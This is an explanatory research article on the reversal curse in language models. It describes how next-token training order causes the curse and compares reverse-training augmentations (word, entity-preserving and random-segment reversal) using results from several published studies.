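# Reverse training and data augmentation against the reversal curse in language models

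## What the reversal curse is and how training order causes it

The reversal curse is the failure of language models to recall a fact when a question reverses the order in which the training text stated it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse* and gave the standard example. A model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may learn to answer "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" and still fail on "Who was the first woman to travel to space?". A person who has learned the sentence can answer both. Several research groups have tried to fix this by changing only the training text, adding copies with the words, phrases or statements in the opposite order.

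A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all large models learn by next-token prediction. The model reads the tokens so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Developers first train the model on a very large body of general text (pre-training) and often continue on a smaller, chosen set (finetuning). The model learns facts during training because they help it predict the next token.

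In a training sentence of the form "A is B", A is the source and B is the target. A forward question gives the source and asks for the target, and a reverse question does the opposite. Forward recall and reverse recall are a model's accuracy on forward and reverse questions, respectively.

### The two-token case

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, reduce the problem to a text of two tokens, x1 followed by x2. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the pair in two equivalent ways:

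p(x1, x2) = p(x1) · p(x2 | x1) = p(x2) · p(x1 | x2)

The joint probability of x1 and x2 can be written as p(x1) p(x2 | x1) or as p(x2) p(x1 | x2), and anyone who knows the full distribution in one form can compute the other. Next-token training on text where x1 comes first uses only the first form. It maximises log p(x1) + log p(x2 | x1). Neither term is conditioned on x2, so training raises p(x1) and p(x2 | x1) but doesn't force p(x1 | x2) to rise. The network also doesn't derive p(x1 | x2) from the other probabilities. When x2 appears in a prompt, the network makes a new prediction using whatever weights respond to x2, and the loss on this pair never included that prediction.

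*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proves a limiting case of the curse for a much simplified one-layer model. The model amounts to a table with one column for each token that can appear in the context, and each column holds a score for every possible next token. All scores start at zero. Training on the sequence "A B" raises the score of B in column A and lowers the other scores in that column. Training never updates column B, because B never appears in the context of a prediction. In the limit, the probability of B given A goes to 1, while the probability of A given B stays at one divided by the vocabulary size, or 0.002% for 50,000 tokens.

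A real network differs from the table because its tokens share weights, so training on "A is B" could in principle also change how the network represents B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this does not happen because each update is computed to improve the prediction of B from A, without regard to any later need to predict A from B. This explanation is only a sketch, and experiments are needed to determine whether large networks behave like the table.

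### Valid and invalid reversals

In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define the curse as a model handling "a R b" well but having trouble with "b R⁻¹ a", where R is any relation between two entities and R⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, "Alice likes Bob" supports "Bob is liked by Alice" but not "Bob likes Alice", so a fair reverse question is "Who likes Bob?" The shorthand "A is B, so B is A" is misleading for most relations because it leaves out the change from R to R⁻¹. Jeon and colleagues point out that only swapping the names may test for a different fault, a tendency to reverse too much.

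Training on reversed text can lead a model to treat a one-way relation as mutual. Kitouni and colleagues trained models on chains in which A points to B and B points to C, then asked which entity comes before B and which comes after. A model that treats every relation as mutual cannot choose between A and C. One of their models, trained with reversed copies that were not marked as reversed, drew the wrong inference 44% of the time.

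A model might fail a reverse question because it has not learned that "father of" and "child of" are inverses, or that "spouse of" is its own inverse, rather than because of the order of the names in training. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations by training small models from scratch on text about invented families. The text stated each relation both ways for most families, but only one way for a test group, such as "A is the father of B". Answering "Who is the son of A?" then requires the inverse relation, but B still comes after A, as it did in training. Under good training conditions, the models answered more than 95% of such questions correctly. Accuracy fell sharply when the question gave B and asked for A. This suggests the models had learned how the relations correspond but could not reliably recall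 the names in the opposite order, at least in a synthetic world with a handful of relations and sentence patterns.

A usable reverse question also needs a single right answer, which a valid forward question does not guarantee. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the example of a film that premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. Asking where the film premiered works, but a festival shows many films, so the reverse question must also name the director. They built their test from Wikipedia, and an automatic check removed 31.5% of the facts that reached it because their forward and reverse questions did not form a valid, non-trivial pair.

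### Fictitious celebrities

The main experiment by Berglund and colleagues used fictitious people, so that no model could have seen them before. GPT-4 generated pairs of names and descriptions, with each description meant to fit only one person. In the NameToDescription set, thirty facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the DescriptionToName set, another thirty put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in thirty wordings that kept its order. The training data also included other facts in both orders, in case the model could learn from them that facts can be reversed. The researchers finetuned GPT-3 on this data, then tested it in both directions with prompts it had not seen.

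The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right description for 50.0% of the NameToDescription prompts and the right name for 96.7% of the DescriptionToName prompts. (The first figure is lower partly because a long description is harder to match word for word than a name.) When the prompts reversed the training order, the scores were 0.0% and 0.1%.

A model that scores zero could still have partly learned the reverse fact, if training made the correct name more likely but not the most likely. Berglund and colleagues checked this on the NameToDescription facts by comparing the probability the model gave to the correct name with the probability it gave to a random name from the training set. Over twelve finetuning runs, three for each of four model sizes, they found no statistically significant difference. In eleven of the twelve, the correct name was slightly less likely than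 the random one. This is close to what the table model predicts, and it counts against the idea that the reverse fact is weakly learned.

Training on more data of the same kind did not help the smallest GPT-3, which still scored 0.0% in reverse with 40,000 documents instead of a few thousand. Newer models finetuned in one direction fail similarly. Jeon and colleagues finetuned Qwen-3.5 4B, a small open model built for reasoning, on statements that link parents and children. It scored 99% to 100% in the trained direction and 1% to 3% in reverse.

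These results show that order matters, but they don't establish that next-token prediction causes the reversal curse. Lv and colleagues found stronger evidence for this by finetuning GLM on the same fictitious names. GLM is a family of models that can train either by next-token prediction or by filling in blanked-out spans using the text on both sides. Under next-token prediction, the 2-billion-parameter GLM scored 69% forward and 0% in reverse. Under blank-filling, with the same starting model and facts, it scored 72% forward and 88% in reverse. The larger GLM scored 0% in reverse under next-token prediction and 74% under blank-filling.

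Reverse recall seems to depend more on what the model has to predict than on whether it sees context on both sides. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared training objectives on four reversal benchmarks and found that reverse recall requires training the model to predict the source itself. A reversed copy of a sentence can do this with ordinary next-token prediction, because the source then comes after the target.

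The reversal curse affects facts a model has stored in its weights. When Berglund and colleagues put a statement in the prompt and asked GPT-3 to reverse it, after three worked examples, every model size scored 100% in both directions, except that the smallest scored 96.67% in one. So a model that cannot name Daphne Barrington when asked about her film can do so if the prompt includes the sentence about her.

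### Real celebrities and their parents

The second question set tests facts from models' pre-training data. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they gave GPT-4 the parent's name and asked for the child, it answered correctly for 33% of those pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

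These 2023 figures are now historical, and they were always less clean than the fictitious ones. The two percentages have different bases. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already produced in the forward direction, so the contrast on those pairs is 100% against 33%. (A chart note in the same paper gives 28% instead of 33%.) The scoring was generous, though, since GPT-4 had ten tries at naming each child and one correct answer was enough. Slightly different prompts might have raised the score. GPT-4's developer may also have trained it to withhold information about private individuals, and a celebrity's mother is often one. The researchers therefore tested the Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The celebrity questions are still indirect evidence, because nobody outside the developers knows how often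 each order occurs in the training text.

Later work on reverse training uses both sets. The fictitious set tests whether a model finetuned on facts in one order can recall them in the other. The real set suits pre-training experiments, where researchers compare "celebrity to parent" with "parent to celebrity".

### The gap in newer models

Calderon and colleagues measured the gap between forward and reverse recall in 2026 on 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Their benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and the order in which a page mentions the two entities determines which question counts as forward. They sampled eight answers to each question. A model got credit for a fact only if it was right more often than not under two wordings. Without intermediate reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts in the forward direction and 74% in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse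 in reverse. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

These percentages cover only facts that the model could complete when given the original Wikipedia passage. This condition might favour forward questions, but the gap remained when the researchers removed it. The gap is far smaller than the one in the finetuning experiments. One likely reason is that the order on one Wikipedia page does not reliably reflect the order in the whole training corpus, which may well state many of these facts in both directions.

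Calderon and colleagues go further and argue that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it. Their evidence is that reverse questions were no harder than forward ones in multiple-choice form. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a multiple-choice question includes the source among its options. A model can start from each option and check whether the known target follows, which is forward recall. A model that reasons before answering may be doing something similar with candidates it generates itself.

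### Why large corpora still leave facts in one order

With enough training text, the problem probably disappears for well-known facts, because someone on the web will have written them the other way round. This may have kept the curse hidden for some time. Less common facts are still affected, and Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. Mentions follow Zipf's law, a pattern in which a few items occur very often and many others rarely occur. Many facts therefore appear only once, and so in only one order.

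A few more mentions of a fact do not change much if writers favour one order. Suppose that nine in ten sentences about a celebrity's family begin with the celebrity, and that each writer chooses the order independently. A fact mentioned three times then appears in only one order 73% of the time, and a fact mentioned ten times does so 35% of the time. Enlarging the corpus adds mentions of facts it already contains, but it also adds new facts that are rarely mentioned.

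Celebrities' parents are a convenient test because the celebrity is famous and the parent usually is not, so the parent's name appears mainly in text about the child. The reversal curse can also affect extremely common text, such as song lyrics, if it appears in only one order. Golovneva and colleagues found that GPT-4 could give the line of the US anthem that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", but gave the wrong line when asked what comes before that one.

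## Reversing the word order while keeping names intact

Next-token prediction can link a target to its source only if the source comes after the target somewhere in the training text. The easiest way to get such text is to reverse the existing text with a program. Golovneva and colleagues at Meta call this reverse training. It doesn't change the model or the training objective, and nobody has to rewrite any facts. The main difficulty is deciding which pieces of the text should keep their normal order, because a model that has learned a name backwards can rarely give it as an answer.

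### The procedure

The method starts from a training set of N samples, each of which may be one sentence, as in most finetuning sets, or an entire document, as in pre-training. A function called REVERSE makes a reversed copy of each sample, for a total of 2N. The researchers shuffle the originals and copies together, so a copy may appear long before or after its original. They train the model on the whole set by ordinary next-token prediction.

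The model still reads and predicts from left to right, but the next word in a reversed copy is the previous word in the original, so in effect the model predicts the original text from end to beginning.

Training on a fully reversed copy of a text teaches a model to predict each token from the tokens that followed it in the original, which training on normal text does not do. Golovneva and colleagues argue that predicting in either direction takes about the same knowledge of the world. For example, filling the blank in "___ is the capital of France" is roughly as hard as finishing "Paris is the capital of ___".

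The researchers compare reversed text to a second language that is about as hard to predict as normal text. A model can easily tell the two apart, so training on one should not hurt its performance on the other. But people ask questions in normal English, so what the model learns from reversed text has to transfer to normal text. Models transfer some knowledge between natural languages, and the researchers hoped the same would happen with reversed text.

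REVERSE can work on units of different sizes. Token reversal reverses the order of the tokens. Since a token is often only part of a word, this also scrambles longer words. Word reversal splits the text into words and punctuation marks, reverses their order and joins them with spaces. Tokenization happens afterwards, so every word keeps its spelling. Entity-preserving reversal does the same but first looks for names and treats each one as a single unit. The group also tried random segment reversal, which cuts the text at random places and needs no name detector.

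### The Tom Cruise sentence

Golovneva and colleagues illustrate the method with a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth. Without the date, it reads:

> Cruise was born in Syracuse, New York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

Word reversal turns it into:

> . Pfeiffer Lee Mary to , York New , Syracuse in born was Cruise

Entity-preserving reversal gives:

> . Mary Lee Pfeiffer to , Syracuse, New York in born was Cruise

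In the original sentence, "Cruise" is the first word, so the model has no earlier words in the sentence to predict it from. In both copies it is the last word, and the model predicts it with the mother's name in context. Answering a question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son requires this link from her name to his.

The researchers found the names with a detector from Flair, an open-source language toolkit. Its design comes from Schweter and Akbik's *FLERT* (2020), which recommends finetuning a language model to label names while giving it the surrounding document as context. The detector identifies which words belong to names and where each name begins and ends. It recognises people, places, organisations and a miscellaneous class that includes nationalities and events. It does not recognise dates, so the birth date in the full sentence, "July 3, 1962", becomes "1962 , 3 July" even in the entity-preserving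 copy. The example keeps "Syracuse, New York" together as one name. A detector that labelled the city and the state separately would produce "New York , Syracuse" instead, with both names still readable.

### Why a reversed name fails as an answer

The trouble with word reversal is easiest to see when the source has several words. Suppose that the training sentence is "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise" and the reverse question is "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" Word reversal adds the copy "Cruise Tom of mother the is Pfeiffer Lee Mary". If C stands for everything in this copy before the mother's name, training raises three probabilities:

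p(Pfeiffer | C), p(Lee | C, Pfeiffer), p(Mary | C, Pfeiffer, Lee)

A correct answer needs three others:

p(Mary | C), p(Lee | C, Mary), p(Pfeiffer | C, Mary, Lee)

The reversal curse recurs inside the name, starting with its first word. The model has to produce "Mary" straight after the mention of Tom Cruise, but the reversed sentence taught it to produce "Mary" only after "Pfeiffer Lee". The original sentence contains the name in the right order, but there the name comes before any mention of Cruise, so the model has never practised producing the name in that order after the cue.

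Kitouni and colleagues explain this more generally using the chain rule, which can factor the probability of a text of D tokens in D! ways, one for each order of predicting the tokens. Next-token prediction trains one of these orders, and reversing every token adds only one more. Answering a reverse question requires another order, in which the target comes before the source but the tokens inside each still run from left to right. They describe such a text as "reversed in chunks". Their example splits Paris into five tokens, one per letter. After "The capital of France is", the model must write P, A, R, I, S, but a token-reversed copy has trained it to write S, I, R, A, P.

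When the source is a single token, reversing every token puts it in the same place as reversing by chunks. This fits their remark that token reversal can help with single-token lookups but fails otherwise. They conclude that reverse training can work only if entities are first identified and kept whole, and they consider finding the right chunks a hard problem in itself. This is part of their case for masking objectives, which do not require locating the start of a name. The conclusion about reverse training is slightly too strong, since reversing text in random segments also keeps many names whole without identifying them, but the argument about order holds for any method that reverses text.

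Coda-Forno and colleagues found evidence that a model must be trained to predict the source, partly by training ordinary left-to-right models with a masking objective. Each training example was a sentence with some parts hidden, followed by the complete sentence, which the model had to predict. With the normal version of this training, reverse recall was 99.5% on a simple artificial task, 45.0% on the fictitious celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. When they hid other parts of the sentence but never the source, reverse recall fell to 0% on all three.

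Token reversal trains the model to predict the source from the target, but still fails on longer names. Predicting the source is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The model must also be trained to write the source in the order it will later have to produce.

### The symbolic task

Golovneva and colleagues first checked this with made-up names, whose length they could control. They randomly paired 10,000 entities of type a with 10,000 of type b. Each name consists of code words, such as "a12 a64" or "b54 b42", with 100 possible words for each position. The training text includes all 10,000 pairs in the forward direction, as in "a12 a64 has a feature b54 b42", but only half of them in the backward direction, as in "b54 b42 is a feature of a12 a64". The other 5,000 backward statements form the test set.

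The model was small, with 8 layers, and trained for 500 passes over the data. Each code word was a single token, so token reversal and word reversal were the same. An answer counted as correct only if the entire name was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Training | 2-word names | 3-word names | 5-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
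| With word reversal | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| With entity-preserving reversal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Standard training fails even though 5,000 pairs appear in both directions and the statements follow only two patterns. The model evidently did not learn a general rule for reversing facts from these pairs. Golovneva and colleagues infer that scaling alone is unlikely to solve the problem. One 8-layer model is weak evidence about scale, although the finetuning results on GPT-3 support the same conclusion.

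Entity-preserving reversal does not add the test sentences to the training data. For a held-out pair, the reversed copy reads "b54 b42 feature a has a12 a64", while the test prompt reads "b54 b42 is a feature of". The training data never includes this pair with the wording "is a feature of", so the model must learn that the two wordings correspond, presumably from the 5,000 pairs that appear in both. A score of 100% shows that it can do this reliably, at least when there is only one relation.

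Word reversal fails more often as names get longer. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble converting between "a12 a64 a22" and "a22 a64 a12", which is much like the original reversal problem. But this doesn't explain why the model scores 95.8% on two-word names, since their word order is reversed too.

Kitouni and colleagues adapted the task and got a much worse result. Their text pairs keys with values, each several tokens long, such as two. In a forward query, the model gets the key and must produce the value, and in a backward query it must produce the key from the value. They trained models on all the pairs and some of the queries, then tested them on the remaining queries. Models with standard training scored 100% on forward queries and 0% on backward ones, and adding token-reversed copies changed neither figure. Making the model predict from right to left on half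 of the sequences gave similar results, so the failure does not depend on how one implements the reversal. When they reversed the text but kept the entities whole, the model solved the task.

The gap may arise from how the two experiments built their names. Kitouni and colleagues gave every key and value its own tokens, whereas the symbolic task reuses the same code words across many names. Reusing words may let a model learn a general procedure for reversing two-word names, which it couldn't learn from names that have no tokens in common. Nobody has tested this explanation. The scores on realistic names, described below, are closer to 0% than to 95.8%, so the success with two-word code names is probably the exception.

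A summary table in the paper by Kitouni and colleagues lists token reversal as solving the retrieval task in both directions. This contradicts the 0% they report, unless the table refers to the single-token version. They also tried token reversal on questions about Wikipedia passages, where it again failed in the backward direction. They did not try entity-preserving reversal there.

### Synthetic biographies

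A more realistic test uses biographies of 100,000 invented people, which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, a member of the group at Meta, had built earlier with Yuanzhi Li. Each person has a unique English name and six attributes: date of birth, city of birth, university, subject studied, employer and place of work. The text comes in two versions, one generated from sentence templates and the other written in freer prose by the language model Llama. Both have five biographies per person, each beginning with the person's full name.

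The name is therefore always the source, and a question that asks for it is a reverse question. A typical question gives all six attributes and asks for the full name of the person who studied Communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, and so on. The answer might be "Anya Briar Forger". Golovneva and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies and on questions about half of the people, so that the models learned the question format. They then tested the models on questions about the other half.

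These are the scores, in per cent, on the template biographies when the question gives all six attributes:

| Training | Full name | Last name only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| With token reversal | 0.0 | 63.7 |
| With word reversal | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| With entity-preserving reversal | 99.0 | 0.3 |

On the biographies written by Llama, the scores were nearly the same. Entity-preserving reversal scored 97.8% on full names, and word reversal scored 99.2% on last names.

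Prediction order again explains why a model can give almost everyone's full name but almost nobody's last name. In an entity-preserving copy, the attributes come before "Anya Briar Forger", so the model learns to produce "Anya" from the attributes and "Forger" only after "Anya Briar". If the question asks for the last name alone, the model has to produce "Forger" directly from the attributes, which it has never practised. Allen-Zhu and Li had already seen the same effect in facts where the model could retrieve a later word only after writing out the earlier ones. Golovneva and colleagues compare the earlier words to the intermediate steps that a model writes when it reasons.

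Word reversal produces the opposite pattern for the same reason. Its copies end in "Forger Briar Anya", so the last name directly follows the attributes and the first name comes two words too late. Token reversal lies in between for last names, probably because the tokenizer splits some of them into pieces, which then appear in the wrong order. The entity-preserving pattern is more useful in practice, because someone who wants a last name can ask for the full name, but a model that can produce only the last name cannot supply the rest.

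Fewer clues make the task harder. With entity-preserving reversal, the model still found 98.8% of full names from four attributes, and 87.8% from only the subject, university and employer. A birth date alone was not enough with any of the reversal methods.

These figures come from models that saw biographies and questions together throughout training, with questions making up 30% of the tokens. The researchers also tried the more usual order, in which the model first learns the biographies and then practises on questions. This lowered the scores, especially when the questions gave fewer attributes. Full-name recall on the template biographies fell from 99.0% to 83.9% with all six attributes, and from 87.8% to 23.9% with three. A plausible reason is that early practice with questions leads the model to store facts in a form it can retrieve when questioned, but the experiment does not test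 this. It does show that a model can still fail at much of the reverse recall when its training text includes reversed copies.

Reversal barely lowered scores on forward questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Most stayed at 99% or above. The lowest score on the Llama biographies was 92.1% under standard training and 90.0% with entity-preserving reversal.

### Fictitious celebrities

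The biography models were small and were trained from scratch. To see whether reversal also helps an existing model learn a few new facts, Golovneva and colleagues finetuned two Llama-2 models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the fictitious celebrities from the original reversal-curse experiments. An answer counted as correct if the right name or description appeared in the first 64 tokens of the output.

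For facts that put the name first, the reverse question gives the description, and the model must supply the name. Both models scored 0% after standard finetuning. With entity-preserving reversal, the smaller model reached 85.0% and the larger one 89.7%. Forward recall barely changed, from 77.3% to 78.3% in the smaller model and from 80.3% to 79.0% in the larger one.

When a fact puts the description first, the reverse question gives the name and asks for the description. Entity-preserving reversal hardly helped with these questions, raising the smaller model's score from 2.3% to 5.7% and the larger model's from 4.0% to 6.0%. The detector does not protect descriptions because they are not names. The reversed copy of "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" ends in "of composer The", so the model learns to write the description backwards. Even if the detector keeps the title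 whole, the words around it still change places. So the method restores reverse recall only for the kinds of thing its detector looks for. The researchers add that descriptions are also harder to produce because they are longer and their wording varies even for the same person.

Several further runs isolate the effect of keeping names whole. All started from the same 1.4-billion-parameter model, whose pre-training data already included reversed text. After finetuning on the new facts with entity-preserving copies, the model named 78.3% of the people correctly. It named 2.7% with word-reversed copies, even though most of the names have only two words, and none without reversed copies.

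When the model learned new facts in one order, without reversed copies, it couldn't answer a single reverse question about them, even though it had already trained on an enormous amount of reversed text. That training had not given it a general ability to reverse facts, so each new fact needed its own reversed copy.

General pre-training still seems to affect how well the reversed copies work. After entity-preserving finetuning, a standard 1.4-billion-parameter model that had seen half as many tokens got 66.7% of the names right instead of 85.0%.

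### Reversed cues and reversed answers

The results suggest that word order matters much less in the cue than in the answer, although the argument about order treats the two alike. In an entity-preserving copy of "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", most of the description runs backwards. The test question gives the description in normal order, yet the finetuned models still found 85% to 90% of the names. Word reversal also scrambles the attributes in a biography, turning "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" into "Technology of Institute Massachusetts", but the models still recalled 99% of last names from attributes in their normal order.

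This makes sense for a network that reads its whole context before it predicts. A film title in the wrong order still contains the same distinctive words, which may be enough to identify the person. But the model writes an answer one word at a time, so it has to get the first word right. Training on thousands of questions may also have helped the biography models match normal attributes to reversed ones. Still, if only some pieces of a text can be kept whole, the likely answers to reverse questions should take priority.

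### Marking the copies as reversed

A reversed copy can also mislead the model if it looks like normal text. Golovneva and colleagues say that a model can tell from the syntax which direction it is reading in, so reversing the words does not reverse the relation. This is surely right for the Tom Cruise sentence, because no English sentence starts with a full stop followed by "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to". Short sentences are riskier. Reversing "Alice likes Bob" gives "Bob likes Alice", which is grammatical but may be false, and only the position of the full stop shows that it is reversed.

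The symbolic task cannot reveal this problem because each entity has exactly one partner, so a model that treated every relation as mutual would still answer correctly. The three-entity chains of Kitouni and colleagues, A ⇒ B ⇒ C, can reveal it, because the correct answer to a question about B is C in the forward direction and A in the backward direction.

With unmarked entity-reversed copies, the model answered 54% of forward questions and 53% of backward questions correctly. Nearly all its mistakes were the wrong inferences mentioned earlier (44%), in which it named the entity on the other side of B. These results are close to a random choice between A and C, probably because the reversed copy of "A ⇒ B ⇒ C" reads "C ⇒ B ⇒ A", which looks exactly like a genuine statement that B points to A. The training text then appears to contain both claims, and the model has no basis for choosing between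 them. The reversed copies therefore also reduce accuracy on forward questions, which a model with standard training should answer correctly.

Putting delimiter tokens around the reversed sequences raised both accuracies to 100% and eliminated the wrong inferences. A delimiter adds almost no overhead, so there is little reason to leave it out, even if longer natural sentences rarely need one. The entity-preserving copies in the experiments by Golovneva and colleagues have no delimiters. None of their tests covers a one-way relation in which the same entity can appear on either side, so it remains unclear how often their models would confuse "likes" with "is liked by".

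### Missed and wrongly cut names

Entity-preserving reversal depends on detecting whole names. If the detector misses "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" completely, the program treats the three words separately and the reversed copy contains "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", just as in word reversal. Detecting only part of the name hardly helps. If the detector marks only "Lee Pfeiffer", the copy contains "Lee Pfeiffer Mary", and if it marks only "Mary Lee", the copy contains "Pfeiffer Mary Lee". Wherever the name is split, reversal puts the piece with the first word last, so the model still learns to produce "Mary" only after another part of the name.

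Other mistakes do less damage. If the detector labels a person as an organisation, the reversal is unaffected, because the program uses only the positions where the name begins and ends. If it marks ordinary words as a name, a few words keep their normal order unnecessarily. If it merges two neighbouring names into one, both remain readable but keep their original order, so the reversed copy cannot help the model answer a question that gives one name and asks for the other.

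Results from Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024) suggest how common the harmful mistakes are. In *CoNLL#*, they trained a detector of the same design and sorted its mistakes on a corrected set of news articles from 1996. The detector missed 25 names entirely and got the boundaries wrong for 135, about five times as many. (It also marked 79 names that were not there and gave 154 names the wrong type.) Some boundary mistakes merged two names, as in "UK Department of Transport", and others cut a name short, as in "World Cup" for "1993 World Cup".

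These numbers are small for a test set of 231 articles. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of real names it finds with the share of its findings that are correct, was 96%. This score counts a name given the wrong type as an error, but that error does no harm in reversal, so the detector is better for this purpose than the score suggests.

Rueda and colleagues found that the detector recognised 98.5% of the names that had appeared in its own training data but 94.0% of those that had not. This difference, which the average doesn't show, matters because reverse training is most useful for facts that the training text states only once or twice, and many of these involve little-known people. The detector has five chances to get a name right if a biography appears in five different wordings, but only one if the fact appears once, and it has probably never encountered the name before.

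Names from outside Britain and the United States are even harder to detect. *Do "English" Named Entity Recognizers Work Well on Global Englishes?* (Shan, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) tested Flair's large English detector, which is from the same family as the one used for reverse training. Its F1 score was 91.7% on the British news articles usually used for testing, and 85.8% on English-language news from Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and indigenous communities in Oceania and Canada. On news from the indigenous communities alone, it was 80.8%.

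In a sentence about the South Korean president Yoon Suk-yeol, a different detector in the same study marked "Yoon" and "yeol" as separate names and left "Suk" unmarked. An entity-preserving copy based on these labels would contain "yeol - Suk Yoon". Shan and colleagues found mistakes with personal names mainly in Asian news, where names often join several parts with hyphens. A model trained on such copies could have good reverse recall for English names but poor reverse recall for Korean or Taiwanese ones, and tests that use only English names would not reveal this.

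Golovneva and colleagues do not report how often the detector erred on their own data or how much those errors reduced reverse recall. The 99.0% on template biographies suggests that it rarely failed there, but those biographies are clean sentences with English names. Web text has headlines in capitals, names in lower case and misspellings. Irregular capitals confused all three detectors that Rueda and colleagues examined. The detector is also slow, and Golovneva and colleagues applied it to only 5% of the text in pre-training.

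## Reversing random segments and whole phrases

A name detector misses some names and keeps only names intact. Two other methods cut the text into pieces of several words without looking for entities. Golovneva and colleagues make the cuts at random. *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a second language model to cut each sentence into phrases. Both methods reorder the pieces but keep the words inside each piece in normal order, so both names and long answers can stay readable.

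### Cutting at random

Random segment reversal starts from the tokenised text. The program cuts it into chunks, choosing each chunk's length at random from 1 to k tokens. It then reverses the order of the chunks and joins them with a special marker token. Without the date, one possible copy of the Tom Cruise sentence is the following, where a vertical bar stands for the marker:

> York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer. | in Syracuse, New | born | Cruise was

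This cut splits "New York" but keeps the mother's name whole. The program makes new cuts every time the sentence comes up in training, so the next copy may split the mother's name and keep the city whole. The marker shows where the normal order breaks off and distinguishes the copy from normal text. The markers add little length. With k = 25, the average chunk has 13 tokens, so the copy contains about one marker for every 13 tokens of text.

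A cut inside a name does the same harm as a detector that finds only part of it, because the piece with the first word ends up last. The method therefore depends on how often an answer falls inside a single chunk. Suppose that the answer has n tokens and stands somewhere in a long text. A chunk of L tokens has L − n + 1 places where the answer would fit, and the average chunk has (k + 1)/2 tokens. Averaging over the possible chunk lengths gives

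P(whole) = (k − n + 1)(k − n + 2) / (k(k + 1))

if k is at least n, and zero if k is smaller. A five-token name stays whole in 7% of copies when k = 5 and in 71% when k = 25.

Golovneva and colleagues varied k on the symbolic task, where the model has to produce a made-up name of two, three or five code words. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Longest chunk | 2-word names | 3-word names | 5-word names |
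|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 22.7 |
| k = 3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.2 |
| k = 5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The model scored 100% whenever k was at least the length of the name, even when most copies split the name. With k = 5, a five-word name at the start of a statement stays whole only if the first chunk has exactly five tokens. This happens in one copy out of five, or about 100 times over 500 passes through the data.

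Chunks shorter than the name do not always fail, and the scores seem to depend on how many pieces the name must be split into. A three-word name with k = 2 and a five-word name with k = 3 each need at least two pieces, and the model still got 98.4% and 79.2% right. A five-word name with k = 2 needs at least three pieces, and the score fell to 22.7%. Word reversal, which splits a name into single words, fits this pattern because its scores also fell steeply as names got longer. Setting k to at least the length of the answer is therefore safe but not strictly necessary, at least for names that reuse a small set of code words.

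### The best chunk length for natural text

Results on the fictitious celebrities show how k affects reverse recall in ordinary sentences. Golovneva and colleagues finetuned a standard 1.4-billion-parameter model with four values of k. For each value, the table gives the model's reverse recall and the share of copies in which a 5-token name or a 15-token description would stay whole, according to the formula above.

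| Longest chunk | 5-token name whole | 15-token description whole | Names recalled | Descriptions recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5 | 7% | 0% | 52.3% | 10.7% |
| k = 10 | 38% | 0% | 85.3% | 33.7% |
| k = 25 | 71% | 20% | 96.3% | 70.7% |
| k = 50 | 85% | 52% | 89.3% | 67.3% |

Recall is much higher than the share of whole copies. Each fact comes in thirty wordings, and the program cuts each wording again on every pass, so even a rare cut occurs several times. The 33.7% for descriptions at k = 10 is more surprising, since a 15-token description never fits in a chunk. But some descriptions are shorter, and the symbolic task suggests that a model can sometimes handle an answer cut in two.

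Both scores dip at k = 50, although longer chunks keep more answers whole. A likely reason is that one chunk then often contains the entire sentence, and a copy with a single chunk is not reversed. A 25-token sentence fits inside the first chunk 52% of the time when k = 50 but only 4% when k = 25. A good k is large enough for a chunk to hold the answer and small enough to separate the answer from the cue. Golovneva and colleagues used k = 25 in their other experiments on natural text.

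The gain over entity-preserving reversal is greatest for descriptions. With entity-preserving copies, which keep only names in their original word order, the same model produced 5.7% of the descriptions. The 7-billion-parameter model improved just as much, from 6.0% to 70.0%. Random cutting treats all words alike, so some of its copies of "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" put the name first and the whole description after it in readable order.

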